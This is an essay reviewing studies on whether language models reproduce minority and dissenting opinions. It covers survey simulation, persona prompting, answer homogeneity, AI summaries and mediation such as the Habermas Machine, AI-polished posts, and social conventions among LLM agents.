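*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared raw and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans. Each model played an interviewee many times and answered in its own words, and another model sorted the answers into Pew's four options. The researchers did this once without describing the interviewee and once for each of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. About 27 in every 100 of the larger raw Olmo model's answers would have to change to match the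 human ones, compared with 43 for its post-trained version. In the other two pairs, the raw version also matched the human answers more closely. The post-trained models still repeated themselves at a temperature of 1.5.

The raw models were still not very good. They did about as well as an even split across the four options, which would also have required changing about 27 in every 100 answers. But they beat the even split on a measure that gives credit for near misses, and they reproduced which groups disagree most with which better than the post-trained models did. So their advantage is not just that their answers are more spread out.

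The results changed when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. The post-trained versions then generally did better than the raw ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, did best, with an error of about 14 in 100. A post-trained model can therefore estimate how many people hold a minority view when asked, even if it hardly ever gives that view itself. This supports the reply, because it suggests that post-training changes which pattern a model continues by default but leaves much of its information about other patterns in place.

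In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in behaviour. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each person actually did, which is effectively a measure of code length. Raw models predicted people better than post-trained models in almost every comparison. The average difference was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations for the Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Overconfidence cannot fully explain it, because the post-trained models' top choice also matched the human choice less often. However, post-training a model called Centaur on data from such experiments made it better at predicting people, even on new tasks, so the effect of post-training depends on what it rewards.

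Researchers who want a stand-in for *p* should thus prefer a raw model, but the leading laboratories do not release theirs.

In 2024, Yang tested seven open reward models, which stand in for human raters, on OpinionQA's questions. Some matched the public's opinions more closely than others, but their rankings of the 60 groups they matched best were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were further from people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups. Telling a reward model which group to answer for had almost no effect on the match, and the small changes were often for the worse.

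A reward model that doesn't take the description into account will penalise the pacifist answer even when the language model is supposed to be answering as a Quaker. That is why the table shows 37% for a reward-trained model with the description and 81% for a raw one. Yang's reward models are old and fairly small, though, and the ones leading developers use today may respond more to context.

### Asking a model to speak for a group

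*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested steering on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, first with no description and then as a member of a particular group. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 971 real people, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Without a description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Yang's reward models favoured different groups, so the default perspective can vary between models.

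Describing the rater brought raw models' ratings closer to those of every racial, gender and educational group. In post-trained models, it increased similarity to some groups and reduced it to others. Asking these models to rate as a Black person lowered their similarity to Black raters by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. For Black women, similarity on offensiveness fell by 0.087. The models exaggerated how much Black raters differ from people in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive, but the description raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's, yet describing the rater as a woman raised the post-trained models' ratings by 0.039.

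To explain dissent as the completion of a minority pattern, a defender of the theory of appropriateness needs the pattern that members of the group follow. A stereotype is a learned pattern too, but it is a pattern in what people say *about* the group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) explains why models confuse the two. Authors seldom state their own race or disability in what they write, so when a text mentions a blind person, the writer may well be sighted.

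Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 American participants. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers tended to be closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. For example, GPT-4, in the role of a person with impaired vision, began its answer about immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

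All four models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups did. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre worked better, and usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. This may be because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. If so, the first lines of a Quaker's journal should be a better prompt than "a Quaker writing in 1750", which no Quaker would have written about himself.

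These models are several generations old, but newer post-trained models still exaggerate the differences between groups. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, those differences were about twice as large as among real Americans in the post-trained models and about 70% as large in the raw models.

### Similar answers from different models

If every model's most likely answer is the same, someone who consults several models will not hear more minority views. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

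In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these figures sound more alarming than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

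Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for 750 metaphors about time. Of the answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, a comparison human writers also favour. The models produced 36 other comparisons, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. When a model gave only one, it hardly ever chose an unusual comparison. This is a small example of the difference between Overton and distributional pluralism. A researcher who asks for a single answer will therefore underestimate how many patterns a model can complete.

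Models may be more reluctant to list political views than harmless metaphors. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models tested rarely expressed positions on the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Neutral wording does not guarantee that a model covers the alternatives. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that answers covering more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

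### Ways to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so the new prompt seems to have shifted probability among ideas the models were already producing.

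A researcher could also ask a post-trained model for the percentages and then draw answers in those proportions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends this kind of approach, which estimates the overall spread of opinion before simulating individuals. If the model's estimate is right, 8% of the simulated people will be pacifists. But the method picks them at random, so it cannot explain why any of them is a pacifist.

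Further training can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present several perspectives in one answer. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to match a culture's values made them better at giving that culture's most common answers and worse at representing its minorities. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that training models to play characters more faithfully made the simulated population less varied.

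Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, found that a model's internal representations of simulated people with different descriptions became hard to tell apart in its upper layers. Their method computes a vector for each trait, such as being religious or unemployed, and adds it to the model's internal state as it writes. It also adds random noise so that two simulated people with the same traits can differ. In four open models, this brought answers closer to the World Values Survey and made them more varied.

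The method has two limitations as a model of dissent. Each trait's vector comes from the model's own answers when it plays someone with that trait, so any stereotype in those answers will probably end up in the vector. The differences between people with the same traits also come partly from noise. If a simulated villager eats apples because of a random number, she has no reason for eating them, and nothing in the method would make her do it again the next day.

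### Dissenters within a group

Most of these studies define a minority by race, religion, party or some other trait that a survey records. That definition works for Alice and her village, but not for Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who dissented from other Quakers, or for Rosa Parks, since the three passengers who gave up their seats were also black residents of Montgomery. A model cannot predict who will refuse from a description that fits both the dissenter and the people who went along.

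Models seem especially poor at reproducing disagreement within a group. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. In the most extreme case, simulated members of the same party differed from one another only 41% as much as real members do, so such a simulation includes very few Democrats who disagree with most Democrats.

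*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) appears to contradict this, because it found that simulated answers were *more* spread out within groups than real ones. The two results may be compatible, since they use different measures. For example, if half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the three middle options uses more of the scale than the group does, but its answers are closer together. Diversity is then higher by one measure and lower by the other, even though the model gives none of the group's strong answers. The same study found no extra error for people with unusual combinations of traits after accounting for small samples. Rarity alone may therefore not be an obstacle, although having an unusual combination of traits is different from holding an unusual opinion.

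A dissenter also has to depart from her group for a reason and stand by her decision, and models have shown weaknesses in both. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), simulated Republicans and Democrats read briefing material and then answered questions about the parties. On questions about the other party, GPT-5.1's partisans moved in the opposite direction from real people. On questions about their own party, they moved in the same direction as real people but too far. Gemini's partisans answered much as real people did about the other party but moved the wrong way about their own. Both models seem to have relied more on stereotypes of partisans than on the briefing material.

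*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that when simulated politicians were shown invented debates with opposing arguments, those whose votes differed most from the model's usual opinions changed sides much more than the others. The model seems to have reverted towards its usual opinions, whereas Lay held out against his church for two decades. The study also notes that a simulated politician faces no consequences for voting against the party group, so its dissent is easier than a real politician's.

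Telling models more about a person has not helped much so far. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available, and this hardly changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), adding more attributes to the descriptions made the simulated people more alike. But the theory of appropriateness relies on people's memories rather than attributes, and few experiments have given models any memories.

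Suppose a model received the memories of everyone in a group where 8% refuse to follow a practice. A forecaster who knows only the 8% figure needs about 0.40 bits per person to record who refused. A model that gives every person a 0.75% chance of refusing needs 0.57, so it predicts worse than that forecaster. The reply would gain real support if adding each person's memories brought a model well below 0.40 bits per person, but not if the model merely rated everyone as more likely to refuse.

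Language models show that a predictor can continue a dissenter's pattern, though often crudely, once the dissenter is in the context. They need no separate faculty of conscience to do this, and the reply is that people don't need one either. But in these studies a researcher chose the context. Nobody chose it for Lay, or for the Quaker planters who had seen the same slaves in Barbados. The theory still has to explain why those slaves stayed in Lay's mind when he sat among other Quakers, and why they did not trouble the planters.

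## What happens to minority views when language models summarise, rewrite and debate?

A researcher who asks a model to answer as a Quaker puts the minority pattern into its context. In everyday use, people ask models to condense public comments, tidy up posts or work with other models, without asking for the minority view in particular. The context may still include the minority's words, but it includes more of the majority's. The model is then in much the same position as Alice at a table where eight people are eating apples.

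### Summaries of public opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised opinions that Americans had written on ten questions, such as tipping and refugee policy. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

The researchers identified minorities in two ways. For the questions on President Trump's tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, they asked 1,000 new participants per question whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs but only about 0.02 on AI.

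The other method used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for answers unusually far from their 20 nearest neighbours, regardless of what people thought of their own opinions. On tariffs, it did this separately for each side and picked out the most isolated tenth, so it found people with unusual reasons for a common position. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten questions the average gap was 0.036, and every model's gap was at least 0.031. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was about 0.001. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 in how well they represented opinions overall.

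The two methods mostly found different people. One participant who felt out of step wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, as many others had. Another, whom the software picked out, valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race but did not feel unusual. Neither is a dissenter in the sense used here, since the first had no firm conviction and the second did not know she was departing from anything. The software would also probably miss an organised minority. If 80 pacifists in a sample of 1,000 gave similar reasons, their answers would resemble one another too closely for any of them to look isolated. The result is therefore better evidence about eccentrics than about people who follow a minority pattern.

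The scoring model is another weakness. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, although the general-purpose models the researchers tried did much worse. It may have trouble recognising an unusual opinion even when the summary includes it. Asking the minority participants to rate the summaries would settle whether it does.

Some loss is also unavoidable in a short text. If a 125-word summary divided its space in proportion to support, a view held by 8% of people would get ten words, enough to mention pacifism but not to explain it.

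### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements of a group's views and lets the group's members object to them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, typically in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many candidate group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election based on those predictions selected the leading ones. Participants ranked these and privately criticised the winner, and the machine used their criticisms to write new versions.

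Participants preferred the machine's statement to a trained human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better, but found no clear difference in whether it included the minority's. The human mediators had no round of criticism, though, and that stage seems to help dissenters most. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements tended to give the minority more than its share. One likely reason is that people who agree with a statement have little to criticise, so dissenters supply most of the new material. This fits pattern completion well, because the model's output moved towards the dissenters when more of their words were in the context.

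Participants' support for the majority position rose after deliberation, even though the statements had incorporated the minority's criticisms. A dissenter's objection could therefore appear in the final text while fewer participants agreed with her than before.

A dissenter's influence on the statement also depends on the election rule. Suppose four members score statement A at 0.9 and the dissenter scores it at 0.1, while all five score statement B at 0.7. A wins by four votes to one if members rank the statements, and by 3.7 to 3.5 if the software adds up the scores. But B wins if the software compares only each statement's lowest score. Tessler and colleagues report that researchers tried both score-based rules in a predecessor of the machine, and that designers could adjust the present election to amplify minority voices. The same models, given the same opinions, could therefore produce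 a statement that ignores the dissenter or one that accommodates her, depending on the rule.

Critics have questioned whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It concludes from this and related criticism that endorsement is not enough and participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Other systems don't look for a single statement. Pol.is, for example, groups people by how they vote on one another's comments, so a minority remains visible as a separate cluster.

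*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. A dissenter would then depend on her representative to keep to her position when most of the others disagreed.

### Polishing people's posts

A model can also change a minority view before anyone else reads it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the versions. They left out rewrites that had changed sides because few users would publish those, but including them made little difference.

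The models shifted opinions anyway. Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards support on every topic in the main test except atheism, and most other models showed similar patterns. Polishing can also favour a minority view. If feminists and opponents of gun control were both in the minority in a particular town, the models would tend to strengthen the feminists' posts and soften those of the gun control opponents.

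A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of whose posts it will soften. The correlation between the opinions models stated and the shifts they introduced was only 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variance in the shifts. On atheism, models expressed a favourable opinion when asked but tended to make posts less favourable. A defender of the theory of appropriateness can say that stating an opinion and revising a post bring up different patterns, but this explains the result only after the fact.

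A better test is to change the context and see whether the shift changes as expected. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this by adding descriptions of various ideologies to the instructions. As the descriptions became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

Small shifts can add up when people read one another's AI-polished posts. In a simple version of the researchers' mathematical model, a post expressing opinion *x* reaches readers as *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion the AI pulls towards and *m* is the share of the original that survives. Readers then average what they see with their starting opinion. Suppose *m* is 0.9, *ν* is 0.8 and the average starting opinion is 0.3. One round of polishing raises the average post to 0.35, a shift of 0.05. If everybody reads everybody else equally and gives their own starting opinion a weight of 0.2, the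 average opinion eventually settles at about 0.44, a shift nearly three times as large.

Stubbornness protects a dissenter's opinion in this model but not her influence. If she starts at 0.05 and hardly moves, readers of her polished posts still see 0.125. Polishing weakens the precedent she sets, much as the test of rewritten memories would, but it happens before her readers form the memory. A platform could run a version of that test with real users who consent, polishing the posts in some feeds but not others. If the reply is right, polishing posts from a dissenter's own reference group should affect her more than polishing posts from strangers.

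### How models settle on a convention

In all these uses, a person wrote the original text, but Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups made up entirely of models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). They used a naming game like the one in which a minority of about 25% could change a human group's convention, except that the agents chose letters from a list. Both partners gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a larger group.

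With three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. Llama 2 took longer. After the first round, agents that had matched their partner almost always repeated their letter, and those that hadn't almost always switched.

When choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memories picked each about half the time, yet all 40 groups settled on M. This happened because of how agents responded to their first few rounds. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The weights contained a preference for M that appeared only when agents had certain memories, so testing agents without memories would not have revealed it.

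These agents gave their latest failure more weight than the number of times each option appeared in their record. Suppose an agent and its partner both played M in one round, and in the next the agent played M again while its new partner played Q. The agent's record contains M three times and Q once, but Llama 3.1 chose Q next 84% of the time. Since the instructions told agents to maximise their points, rational choice could explain this result as easily as pattern completion.

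Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they learned from published research. When they showed the instructions to 14 models, most identified the task as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agents following a memorised script would have kept to an established letter, but a committed minority could make the agents they tested abandon it.

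This answer rules out a script with a fixed ending, but "match what your partner did last time" is also a familiar pattern and would allow a reversal. The theory of appropriateness is also compatible with agents having learned the pattern from books, since people learn patterns from books too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

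The raw version of Llama 3.1 fits the theory less well. The previous section gave reasons to prefer raw models as stand-ins for the network *p*, but this one hardly responded to precedent. After both players had chosen the same name, it repeated that name 69% of the time for one name and 47% for the other. The post-trained version did so at least 99% of the time. The two versions were tested with different names, so the comparison is not exact, but much of the agents' sensitivity to precedent in this game may come from post-training.

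### How many holdouts overturn a convention?

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. The number of added agents needed to convert the rest depended on the model and on whether the group had first agreed on the letter its model favoured.

| Model | Group size | Holdouts needed to overturn the stronger letter | Holdouts needed to overturn the weaker letter |
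|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

All four models are now obsolete, and the Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, which may have made them easier to convert. But the range is too wide to describe with a single tipping point, and the 67% figure is a majority.

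Leibo and colleagues cite this experiment to support their claim that changing a convention generally takes collective action. The Llama 3 result is an exception, because a single holdout among 48 agents was enough. However, that holdout was pushing the group towards a letter the model already favoured, and moving the group away from that letter took six holdouts. A lone dissenter may likewise succeed when her neighbours are already disposed to agree with her, even if their behaviour has not yet shown it.

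The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter, Q, without any holdouts, although every agent remembered only Q. The agents' responses to shorter histories suggest how this happened. After two rounds in which everyone had played Q, an agent chose M about 1.1% of the time, while the opposite departure, from M to Q, happened only about 0.1% of the time. If the 1.1% rate also held with longer memories, the chance of at least one of 24 agents choosing M in a given round would be about 23%. A partner who had matched on Q once and then met M would switch to M 94% of the time.

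This is an example of a first departure that arises from a random draw and then spreads by precedent. It does not explain Benjamin Lay's dissent, because the agent that first played M had no conviction about it and would have gone back to Q if its partners had kept playing Q.

### Can a model hold out against a majority?

The holdouts in the naming game never gave in because the researchers had fixed their answers. The ordinary agents gave in easily, but they had no correct answer to defend. Being able to choose whom it interacts with might help a model keep a minority position. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, simulated agents discussed political issues and chose whom to interact with. They formed opposing camps, but when the researchers imposed a random or fixed network instead, one camp's opinions came to dominate. This fits the reply, since agents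 that can seek out others who agree with them still have supporting precedents in their context.

The other result suggests that an agent's support can come from the model's weights. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* reports that agents in earlier simulations tended to reject false claims, often because of safety filters. An agent that keeps to the truth for this reason is relying on its training and would not need an ally in the conversation. In the previous section, the simulated European politicians who changed sides most lacked this support because their votes conflicted with the model's usual opinions.

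A model that drops its assigned position as contrary messages pile up behaves as the theory predicts. The assigned role also makes up less of the context as the debate goes on. If a 200-word description of a dissenter is followed by six rounds in which five opponents write 100 words each, the description is about 6% of the text. Defenders of the theory should have to explain, before the debate starts, why a model would keep its position.

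Researchers can test such an explanation more directly in a model than in a person, because they can delete part of the model's context. They could assign a model a minority position with reasons, let the majority argue against it, and compare three versions of the debate: one that leaves the reasons in place, one that repeats them before each turn, and one that removes them after the first turn. If the model keeps its position only while the reasons are present, its dissent depends on the context. If it keeps its position after they are gone, researchers would also have to remove its earlier statements, which are also precedents it could follow. Any remaining resistance would have to come from the weights or from what the opponents' messages revealed about the deleted position.

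The same approach could test a model as the dissenter in a human group, like the truthful partner who helped Asch's subjects resist the majority. Everyone would read the same objection, but some would be told that a person wrote it and others that a model did. According to the theory, people ask what a person like them does, so an objection from a model should be a weaker precedent. If people told that a model wrote it were just as willing to disagree with the majority, they may have needed only to hear the objection, regardless of who made it.
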